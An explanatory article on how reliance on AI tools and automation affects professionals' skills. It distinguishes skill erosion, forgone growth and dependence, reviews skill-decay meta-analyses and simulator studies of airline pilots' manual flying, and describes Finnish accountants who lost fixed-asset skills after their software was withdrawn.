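# Skill Loss and Dependence on AI Tools among Professionals

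## What losing a skill means, and what can be mistaken for it

Skill loss through the use of artificial intelligence (AI) is a decline in what a person can do without an AI tool after a period of working with one. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how trained skills fade, and aviation researchers have asked for decades how autopilots affect the people who supervise them. As chatbots and image-reading software entered clinics, call centres and software firms, the same question came up for doctors, support agents, consultants and programmers. Many programmers now work with an AI coding assistant, which writes, explains or repairs code on request, or with a coding agent, which does so over many steps with little supervision.

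A single test can't show whether someone has lost a skill. For example, two programmers who have each used an AI assistant for three years might both score 50 out of 100 on the same test without it. If the senior programmer would have scored 70 three years earlier and the junior one 40, the senior has dropped 20 points and the junior has gained 10, but nobody could tell this from the current scores alone. Even the earlier scores wouldn't show how much the junior programmer would have improved without the assistant. She might have reached 65 by now if she had written all her own code.

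### Terms

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the AI tool or automation. Skill is the ability that unaided performance draws on. A single test measures skill imperfectly, because effort and recent practice also affect the score.

Skill erosion is a decline in a skill that the person demonstrably had before. Showing it requires a baseline, a measurement of unaided performance from before the tool came into use. A skill never acquired is one the person lacked before using the tool and did not gain while using it. Forgone growth is the improvement a person would have made over the same period without the tool, and it can affect a beginner or someone fifteen years into the job. Estimating it requires a comparison group of similar people who did not use the tool over that period. The programmers in the example took a withdrawal test, in which people who have been using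 a tool do the task without it.

Dependence is being unable or unwilling to do the work without the tool, whether or not the person has lost skill. A programmer who stops work whenever the assistant is down, but who would still score 70, is dependent but has lost no skill.

"Deskilling" can be confusing because one literature uses it for a fall in the skill a job requires and another for a fall in what a worker can do. The word spread through the debate over Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that managers break up crafts, keep the planning for themselves and leave workers with simple operations that lower-paid workers can do. One of his examples was the numerically controlled machine tool, whose operator no longer needs a machinist's training once someone in an office has prepared the instructions.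 The job now requires less skill, but a machinist who moves to watching the machine may be as skilled as ever, at least for a while. Over time, the first kind of deskilling can lead to the second, because a job that no longer requires a skill also stops giving practice in it.

Medical writers use "de-skilling" to describe a change in the person. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from two other conditions. De-skilling is the erosion of a skill the clinician already has, never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill because AI displaces the thinking that would have formed it, and mis-skilling is learning a distorted skill by accepting wrong or biased AI output without checking it. The paper credits the three terms to Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, whose October 2025 *Lancet* essay is quoted in HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025).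 They may not have been the first to use them. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin published a review for clinical teachers, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), two months earlier, and Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* summarises that review with the same three terms. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls never-skilling "upskilling inhibition" and attributes the harm to trainees no longer working through hard cases themselves.

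Never-skilling among doctors is still an inference. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that a May 2026 Perspective article in *Nature Medicine* warns of it but concedes that there is no direct evidence from medical training. The Perspective's argument rests on learning theory and on studies outside the clinic. Mis-skilling can be mistaken for erosion, because a doctor who has learned a wrong rule from a tool will score below her baseline on the cases the rule covers. She has forgotten nothing, though, and ordinary practice may not correct the error.

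### The accounting

Three scores are enough to keep these possibilities apart. Let S0 be a person's score before the tool arrived, SA the unaided score after a period of working with it, and SN the score the same person would have had after the same period without it. Then:

- erosion = S0 − SA
- forgone growth = SN − S0
- shortfall caused by the tool = SN − SA

The shortfall is the sum of the other two quantities, because S0 cancels: (S0 − SA) + (SN − S0) = SN − SA. Four invented people illustrate how the same shortfall can arise in different ways.

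| Person | S0 | SA | SN | Erosion | Forgone growth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who declines | 80 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mid-career worker who stalls | 60 | 60 | 75 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Novice | 20 | 35 | 60 | −15 | 40 | 25 |
| Manager who would have declined anyway | 80 | 70 | 70 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

Most people who talk about losing a skill have the expert's case in mind. She would have stayed at 80 without the tool but has slipped to 70, so the tool caused the whole drop.

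A study that compared the mid-career worker only with his own past would find no change and report no harm, even though he is 15 points worse off than he would have been. His employer may never learn of this, because no record shows a drop.

The novice improved from 20 to 35, so her erosion is negative. She is still 25 points behind where she would have been without the tool, the largest shortfall of the four, and those 25 points are skill she never acquired. Her manager, seeing only the improvement, might well credit the tool with teaching her.

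The manager has the same two observable scores as the expert, 80 and then 70. His skill loss is real, but he moved from doing the work to running meetings about it and would have fallen to 70 with or without an AI tool. Only SN distinguishes him from the expert, and it cannot be observed because nobody can live the same three years both with and without the tool. Researchers can estimate SN from a comparison group, but the quality of the estimate depends on how similar the groups were at the start. People who take up a tool eagerly may already have been tired of the work, or may have been learning fastest. Random assignment removes that problem, which is one reason even short experiments are valuable evidence here.

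The shortfall can be negative. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two meta-analyses of pocket calculators in schools, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators had better operational and problem-solving skills. For those pupils, SA exceeded SN. They suggest that generative AI might break this pattern because a calculator takes over the arithmetic but leaves the user to compose the answer, while generative AI can do that too. They treat this as a hypothesis with early and weak support.

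### How skills fade without practice

The usual explanation of erosion is disuse, and the standard source on disuse is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many earlier studies. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, gathered 189 data points from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped, and took a test again later. To put such different tasks on one scale they used the effect size d:

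d = (mean score at the later test − mean score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a group finishes training with a mean score of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and averages 66 when it returns. The effect size, d, is then −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person returning scores below about 92 per cent of the people who had just finished training. Arthur and colleagues misread the statistic when they say that the average participant after the gap performed "at less than 92% of their performance level" before it. An effect size does not measure the percentage of the old score that remains, which in this example is about 83 per cent.

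According to the abstract, the loss grows from almost nothing immediately after training to about −1.4 after more than a year without practice. The pattern is less regular in the paper's table, which leaves out 11 outliers.

| Time without practice | Data points | Mean d |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.03 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.54 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.95 |
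| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.42 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.04 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.28 |

The figure for gaps longer than a year is −1.28, from three data points, and the value closest to −1.4 is for gaps of three to six months. The losses do not rise steadily with time, presumably because each row pools different tasks and different people. About 88 per cent of the data points came from laboratory studies. The table shows that freshly trained people often lose a great deal within weeks or months, but it cannot be used to predict a radiologist's skill after two years.

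Averaged over all intervals, people lost more skill on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). They lost about three times as much on tasks scored for accuracy as on tasks scored for speed. The larger loss on cognitive tasks worries people because AI mostly takes over the cognitive part of a job.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes a 2013 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues that covered only tasks relevant to organisations and found smaller losses, about −0.7 after three to six months. Tatel also repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same era, keeping only skills with a motor component, such as typing or a surgical procedure. The average accuracy loss within the first week fell from about one standard deviation to 0.13. Much of the early loss in the older figures therefore probably came from material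 such as nonsense syllables, which people memorise and soon forget.

Tatel and Ackerman (2025) pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a journal article that grew out of Tatel's dissertation. They had far more data than the 1998 analysis and treated time as a continuous quantity. Losses grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People had lost half of what they gained in training after roughly 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by mixed measures. In Tatel's dissertation, the same kind of model puts the accuracy loss after a year at about 1.2 standard deviations. A fall of one standard deviation takes a person from the middle of the group to the 16th percentile. This meta-analysis is better than the 1998 one but less relevant to most office work, because it covers skills that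 use the hands as well as the mind, and not tasks such as finding a bug or auditing a set of accounts.

The people in these studies had typically just reached some criterion of competence, while a professional using AI tools may have ten years of practice. Practice beyond the point of proficiency protects a skill. Tatel cites an older meta-analysis that found a moderate benefit, although Arthur and colleagues, with usable information for only 30 data points, found little. The laboratory figures may therefore overstate how much skill an expert would lose.

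The other gap is that the people in these studies had stopped performing the task, whereas a radiologist with an AI assistant still reads scans every day. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that disuse can happen inside a task. In their account, the user still performs the task, but the tool does the recognising and weighing, and the user's skill at those parts fades as if they had stopped doing the task altogether. They expect the decay to be worse than with older automation, because AI takes over more of the thinking, and cognitive skills decay faster. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is theoretical, and when they wrote the paper they knew of no research on what AI assistants do to users' skills. Continued partial practice may also limit the loss. Tatel found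 that accuracy held up better in groups that had even infrequent chances to perform the task, and most users of an AI tool have frequent ones.

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, puts practice and disuse into a single equation. Write c for competence, which he scores as performance with the tool withdrawn, and x for the share of steps the user hands to the tool. Then

dc/dt = r(1 − x)(m − c) − μxc

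Here r is the speed of learning, μ the speed of atrophy, and m the most that a person can learn by working with that tool. The steps people do themselves raise their competence towards m, and the steps they hand over lower it. Handing over more steps shrinks the learning term, which is forgone growth, and enlarges the atrophy term, which is erosion. If x is one half, r equals μ and m is 100, competence moves towards 50 from any starting point. A senior programmer who starts at 70 and a junior who starts at 40, with the same tool and the same habits, would therefore both move towards 50.

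In Krakauer's full model, x also changes, because people hand over more once their competence falls below a threshold, which lowers their competence further. Two users of the same tool can therefore settle into opposite, lasting states depending on what each had learned first. In his simulations, a user who never learned the task becomes dependent when the tool's availability reaches about 0.38 of the maximum, while a well-trained user does so only at about 0.87. These numbers follow from the parameters he chose. He also estimates half-lives of 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones by fitting the 1998 data, but the data don't support that precision because Arthur and colleagues never published separate curves over time for the two kinds of task. The model is most useful for identifying what to look for, especially whether the outcome depends on the order of learning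 and tool use.

### Other reasons for a low score

The three scores are all test results, so anything that lowers the withdrawal score but not the baseline will look like erosion. If the expert whose skill has fallen from 80 to 70 also scores five points below her current ability on the day of the withdrawal test, she will appear to have lost 15 points.

Low effort is the most obvious thing that can be mistaken for skill loss. People try less hard on a test that has no consequences, and someone who will soon have the tool back may see little point in struggling without it. A low score could therefore reflect a lack of ability or a lack of effort, though researchers can reduce this ambiguity by paying for results or recording the time spent. A change of pace can also mislead researchers. A participant who has grown cautious may work more slowly and make fewer mistakes, and whether this counts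 as a loss depends on whether the researcher measured speed or accuracy. Tatel found that changes in speed and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.16) in the studies that reported both.

Performance may also drop because the task has changed. Arthur and colleagues compared studies that retested people in the same room, using the same procedure, with studies that changed something. The loss was −0.94 where conditions matched and −2.07 where they differed. This was the largest contrast in their analysis, although the −2.07 figure is based on only four data points. Taking an assistant away from someone who has used it for a year also changes the conditions, because the prompts are gone and the work no longer arrives in the same order. Some of the drop measured in a withdrawal test will therefore be due to unfamiliarity.

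A lack of warm-up can also make skill loss look worse than it is. In 1906 the psychologist Edgar Swift published an experiment on himself, in which he practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. He and other early experimenters did worse at first but got back to their old level in far less time than it had taken to reach it, which is why the speed of relearning can serve as a test of whether someone once had a skill. A single cold attempt therefore exaggerates the loss. An average over ten attempts hides it, because people relearn during the test, and this is one of the reasons Tatel gives for why 378 of his 1,352 effects showed people doing better after the gap than before it. The right measure depends on the job, and for cardiac massage it is the first attempt, because there is no chance to practise beforehand.

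Harder cases can lower a person's score even when their skill has not changed. One study found that endoscopists detected fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies without AI after the software was introduced. Margondai and colleagues relay the objection that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The same problem arises wherever a tool takes the easy work. A support agent who receives only the tickets that a chatbot failed to resolve will look worse each month on the same measure.

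Automation bias means accepting a tool's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. It needs separate treatment because it operates while the tool is on. In one study of prescribing that *Beyond Time Saved* cites, clinicians abandoned a correct initial judgement in about 5 per cent of cases after wrong automated advice. Macnamara and colleagues describe the related habit of letting system errors pass unexamined. They cite syntheses finding that, at least under heavy workload, automation starts to do more harm than good when its accuracy falls below around 70 per cent, though some users kept relying on less accurate systems. They also note that the bias ends when the tool is removed. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing may find it the next morning with the software off. Her mistake is evidence about how she works with the tool, but it does not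 establish SA. A good score on a withdrawal test would not show that she checks the tool properly either.

### Whether people notice their own decline

Macnamara and colleagues think people who use AI are unlikely to notice that they are losing a skill, which would make asking them an unreliable way to measure the loss. Someone who has stopped doing a task expects to be rusty, but a surgeon with an AI assistant keeps operating and takes her successful operations as proof of her own ability. She has no occasion to find out how well she would choose a technique or navigate difficult anatomy alone. Assisted work also goes well and feels easy for learners, who may mistake that ease for understanding.

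The part about people who stop practicing has some support. Tatel describes surgical residents who felt that their technical skills had declined when they returned from research posts, and the faculty supervising them felt the same. Tatel also describes military physicians returning from deployment, who were less confident in a procedure the less they had done of it while away. Both groups could infer a decline from an obvious break in practice.

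The evidence is thinner for people who never stop. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which users who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but stayed just as confident. This fits the argument, but failing to catch mistakes while using the tool is closer to automation bias than to lost skill. Researchers running a withdrawal test could easily check the argument directly by asking participants to predict their scores first, then comparing their prediction errors with those of people who had never used the tool.

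## Airline pilots and flying by hand

Researchers have run withdrawal tests on airline pilots for decades by switching off the automation in a flight simulator. Pilots are a good first case because they all trained to fly by hand and passed a test of it, so there is less doubt than in other professions that they once had the skill. But a pass is a weak baseline because it doesn't show how far a pilot was above the required level. If a pilot later declined from excellent to adequate, the licence record would not show it.

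In a modern airliner, the flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, and the autopilot and autothrottle can make them. The flight management computer holds the route, tracks the aircraft's position and changes course at each waypoint. An alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and often recommends a response. The crew are supposed to check all of this as it happens, for example by making their own estimate of where the descent should begin. According to the safety article *Pilot Handling Skills*, airline pilots typically fly by hand only for the first and last few minutes of a flight, so a pilot who logs 900 hours in a year may have flown fewer than five of them manually.

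### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of how automation affects operators' skills is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has usually already gone wrong.

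Bainbridge thought the same would happen to knowledge. People quickly recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by working with it and seeing the results. The first people to monitor an automated plant had run it by hand. She reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Her paper covers both the erosion of skills and the failure to acquire them, which medical writers named separately decades later.

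She also described a problem that involves no loss of skill. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that feel and may do badly for that reason alone. The simulator studies mostly avoid this problem because the pilots knew from the start of an exercise that they would be flying by hand.

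She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She based all of this on what psychologists knew about skill and memory, and did not test any operators before and after automation.

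### Hand control and thinking in a Boeing 747

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both kinds of skill in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who were paid volunteers with an average of 17,844 flying hours. All 16 said that when they first trained, they had practised a lot of hand flying on "raw data", meaning without the autopilot or flight director. Only two said they still did so at least sometimes.

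The pilots first flew a programmed route with different amounts of automation. On the arrival, they missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots 4 of 48 times with the autopilot on, and 11 and 7 of 48 times in the two hand-flown conditions. They made altitude errors of more than 300 feet 1 of 48 times with the autopilot on and 5 of 48 times in each hand-flown condition. Neither these differences nor those on the approach were statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, the climb away from the runway after abandoning a landing. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control was largely intact, though rusty.

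They then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none of the 16 still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so they evidently remembered how to use the equipment. Keeping track of the flight was harder. Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away. One pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

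For the last test, the experimenters secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Strayed from altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

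Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. During the airspeed fault, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning but only five added thrust, and half the pilots triggered the warning four or more times. The test was severe because no reliable airspeed reading remained in the cockpit and the copilot, who was working for the experimenters, gave no advice. Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

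Casner and colleagues suspected that the pilots who fared worst had stopped following the flight when the automation was on. About every two minutes, they asked each pilot whether he was thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). These results would fit a loss of skill from years of inattention, but a pilot whose mind wanders during an experiment will also make more mistakes in it, even if he has lost no skill.

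Casner's study tested 16 pilots once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group. Its contrast between manual and cognitive skills therefore depends on the assumption that the pilots were once about equally good at both. They might always have found beacon navigation with an unhelpful copilot harder than holding a speed. Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established template for deskilling through AI, and they cite this study as evidence.

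The contrast is still plausible because other evidence supports it. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying and retested them four months later. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. The meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues also supports the contrast.

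### Recent practice

Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. Two other research groups measured how precisely pilots flew, and both found differences between pilots with and without recent practice.

Ebbatson's doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a mainly short-haul airline who had just passed a routine licence check. Each flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. Examiners rated the handling skills of 78 per cent of the pilots as desirable and those of the other 22 per cent as tolerable but notably weaker.

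The pilots had flown between zero and ten extended approaches by hand in the previous month, with an average of three. Those who had flown more kept a steadier airspeed on the approach and made smaller control movements, much like Bainbridge's experienced operator. The correlation between the number of manual approaches and the variation in speed was −0.44, after controlling for total flying hours. Total flying hours did not predict performance. Hours on older, less automated aircraft were related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how closely the aircraft kept to its path.

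Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than career hours of manual flying. His tables support this less strongly than he suggests, because he appears to have used a more lenient statistical test for recent practice. The same correlation of −0.38 has a p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real relationship) of 0.005 for recent practice and 0.010 for career hours. Under the stricter test, recent practice would have five significant correlations and career hours six, out of roughly 70 measures, and chance alone would produce three or four. The airspeed result is the strongest evidence in the study. It passes the stricter test comfortably, and poor airspeed control is a factor in many accidents that investigators attribute to manual handling.

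*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested a larger sample of pilots at a European airline. The airline's roster department selected 126 pilots at random, which is better than using volunteers, who might be unusually confident of their flying. The pilots fell into four groups. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, gives their backgrounds.

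| Group | Pilots | Mean flying hours | Landings flown in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Haslbeck and Hoermann had each pilot fly a simulated approach to Munich without autopilot or flight director, in gusty wind and light rain with cloud down to 270 feet. They measured how far the aircraft strayed from the radio beams that lead down to the runway. The strongest predictor of these deviations was the pilot's fleet, and long-haul pilots flew less precisely. The researchers concluded that recent practice predicts fine hand control better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

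However, the effect of recent practice is almost impossible to separate from that of fleet here. Short-haul pilots made about 16 landings a month and long-haul pilots about three, so any other difference between the fleets could explain the gap. The most obvious is the aircraft, since the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots an A340. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

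In the study's second analysis, 78 per cent of short-haul flights but only 57 per cent of long-haul flights showed a pattern of constant small corrections when following the glideslope, the beam that sets the angle of descent. On most of the other flights, pilots let the aircraft settle slightly off the beam, which is less work. Pilots were told to fly as accurately as possible, but some of the gap between the two groups may still reflect how much effort they thought worth making. Equally, corrections may take more effort for an unpractised pilot, in which case the easier strategy is itself a symptom of lost skill.

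These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because a pilot can drift further from the beam than he used to and still stay well within the limits they set for an error.

### Lost, or lower from the start

These three studies compared pilots who had practised different amounts and did not follow the same pilots over time. Ebbatson calls his work "effectively a cross-sectional analysis". Pilots who trained on automated aircraft may never have flown as well by hand as older pilots, in which case a weak score would mean they never acquired the skill rather than lost it.

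Changes in flight training do not easily explain the gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots at the European airline. Long-haul pilots had left flight school about six years earlier than short-haul pilots of the same rank. If newer pilots had learned less hand flying in training, the short-haul pilots should have done worse, but they did better. Ebbatson's findings also weigh against this explanation. Some senior pilots in his sample had started on older aircraft such as the Boeing 707, while others had spent almost their entire careers on automated ones, but hours on the older types did not predict how accurately a pilot flew.

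This evidence comes from pilots tested by 2013 and may not hold for those who qualified later. McKenney observes in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that skills once thought of as "typical" for a pilot now count as "basic or reversionary". Casner and colleagues warn that their results assume pilots had first mastered the skills, and might not hold if early training in hand flying were reduced.

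Cause and effect could also run the other way, with good hand-flyers choosing to fly by hand more often. Ebbatson notes that how often pilots do so depends partly on their attitude to it. This problem matters less at the European airline, where a pilot's fleet largely determined how many landings they got.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, with a fixed standard in place of an earlier score. Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the level that the United States requires for an airline transport pilot certificate. Any pilot who held that certificate must once have met the standard, so skill loss is the natural explanation. But candidates prepare for a certification test, so some of the drop could be due to a lack of warm-up. None of these studies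 measured how quickly pilots recovered with a few practice flights, which would have helped to distinguish temporary rustiness from a more lasting loss of skill.

The pilots in Gillen's study believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but 77 per cent of Ebbatson's sample thought that flying automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. The question was leading, but the result suggests that people can suspect a decline while still doing the job every day.

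There is good evidence that pilots lose some fine hand control, and the loss appears modest. The failures in navigation and diagnosis look more dangerous, but there is less evidence that pilots were once better at those tasks. Ebbatson proposed testing the same pilots at intervals as they moved from manual to highly automated aircraft, though he expected this to be expensive and some pilots to drop out.

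### What regulators have done

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include hand flying in both training and ordinary flights. Later that year, a joint government and industry working group recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise flying by hand. In 2016 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight, and was not well placed to determine how often they flew manually. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recounts these events.

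The FAA also revised its training rules to put more weight on manual handling and stall recovery. For ordinary flights, it has relied mainly on advice. Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reported on draft guidelines that suggested more opportunities for manual flying, and AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* noted that the document's recommendations were not mandatory.

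Requiring pilots to fly by hand with passengers on board carries risks. Pilots told Ebbatson that deciding whether to do so was a "catch 22", because switching off the automation adds workload and the risk of straying outside limits, while leaving it on lets the skill fade. His thesis opens with the case of an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly a manual approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They became slightly high, could not stabilise the approach and struck the tail on the runway.

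The binding American rule requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and three landings in their aircraft type during the past 90 days, and Gan and Gan still cite it in September 2026. Long-haul first officers in the European study averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90. That is more than twice the American minimum, yet their group flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots. The rule also doesn't specify how many minutes of hand flying each landing must include.

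Concern about pilots' hand-flying skills has continued in 2026, though mainly outside the airlines. In November, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reported a safety committee's warning that reliance on autopilots and a decline in these skills can contribute to fatal crashes in general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying.

Airline pilots may soon do less hand flying. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, describes what is reportedly the first automated takeoff system for commercial passenger jets. Takeoff is one of the few parts of a flight that airline pilots still routinely fly themselves. If the system comes into general use, the FAA will have to decide whether an automated takeoff counts towards the three takeoffs that pilots must make every 90 days.

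## Accountants whose asset software was withdrawn

Accountants at a Finnish firm that keeps the books for other companies left a whole task to asset software, and had little reason to do it themselves until management withdrew the software in 2015. Researchers heard about this by chance while interviewing staff about automation in general. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gave a first account based on 18 interviews with 16 people. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 25 interviews, also with 16 people.

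Most of the people the researchers interviewed had little to do with the program. By their count, only four employees experienced the loss of skill themselves, evidently three accountants, given the pseudonyms Sue, Amy and Mary, and their team leader, John.

### The task and the program

The task was fixed asset accounting. Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, machines and cars, and accountants spread their cost over those years as depreciation. In Finland, a company's accounts and tax return can show different depreciation. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and in the first year writes off €10,000 in its accounts and €25,000 on its tax return. Someone then has to record the €15,000 difference and keep track of it in later years, or the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn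 it mostly by doing it.

Before 2008 the firm used a customised module in its general business system, which left a lot of manual work. It then bought a specialised program. The accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation for both purposes, filled in the tax form and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*

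The two papers differ on how long the firm used the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was over a decade, while the 2023 article dates the program to 2008 and gives seven years. The seven-year figure is probably right, since it comes from a longer investigation and a more detailed timeline.

### What happened when it went

The accountants had to take over from a working program because senior managers wanted one standard system for the whole company, whereas Bainbridge's operators have to take over when a machine breaks down. The managers did not realise how much the old program did. Its replacement had no special functions for fixed asset work, so the accountants went back to Excel. They had asked for features to be carried over, but they could not name everything the old program had been doing. Sue recalled that the planners had left out a "luxury feature" without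 knowing that it allocated the depreciation differences.

For up to two years, nobody made those allocations. The balance sheets stopped matching, and the tax agency and clients began to ask why. The accountants also struggled to calculate the right figures for the tax reports. When the head of the unit, a skilled fixed asset accountant herself, asked one of them where some numbers came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. The firm had to hire the program's vendor, whose consultants traced the missing amounts and produced correct reports.

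The accountants then taught themselves by looking up old client records in an offline copy of the program and working backwards from its spreadsheets to its method. They also read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. According to the interviews, their skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the withdrawal, but nobody tested them.

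Joona Ruissalo, who co-wrote the 2023 article, sees a similar risk with generative AI. In an interview with Athow (*Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, 2025), he said that when a vendor replaces a model, a prompt that used to produce correct figures may stop working.

### Two vicious circles

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two loops, one for the person and one for the firm. They adapted both from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix relieves a problem but weakens the slower remedy. For example, a tired person might drink coffee instead of sleeping properly.

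The personal loop starts with a tedious task, which gives accountants a reason to rely on the program. Because it makes no visible mistakes, they stop worrying about it. They then stop following how the program reaches its figures, keeping up with tax law, and checking the reports before sending them. Amy often stopped listening during internal training because the program would handle the new rules anyway. Mary copied its suggested answers into her replies to the tax office. Over time, accountants forget what they knew and don't learn what has changed. The task would now be harder to do by hand, which makes the program even more attractive.

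In the firm's feedback loop, the program frees up time, so the firm gets more done and managers see nothing wrong. They put little effort into maintaining skills, and the staff pay even less attention. One accountant, appointed as "key user", went to outside training and passed on what they learned. The firm only encouraged the others to attend training, and never assessed their skills.

The program's good design made the problem worse. Esko Penttinen, another of the researchers, told Athow that the program was in a way "too perfect". It also had a help key that showed how it had reached a figure. The accountants rarely pressed the key, but the researchers think they were more comfortable relying on the program because they knew an explanation was available.

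The interviews support the early steps of the personal loop well, because the accountants were describing their own behaviour and it reflected badly on them. The last step, from less skill to more reliance, has much less support. The accountants relied on the program almost completely while they had it, so their reliance had little room to grow, and they could not notice a task getting harder when they weren't doing it. After the withdrawal they pleaded for the program's functions to be built into the new system, but John had been just as keen on the program in 2008, before any skill had eroded. A chain from reliance to inattention to loss of skill would fit the evidence as well as a loop.

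The researchers also showed their model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it clear and relevant. This suggests that accountants recognise the pattern, but it does not test whether the causes in the model are correct.

### Who had a skill to lose

Sue and John had done fixed asset accounting before the firm introduced the program. Sue had been at the firm for 15 years, and John joined in 2008 with experience from elsewhere. Sue told the interviewers that she felt uncertain how to carry out a task she used to do, which was skill erosion.

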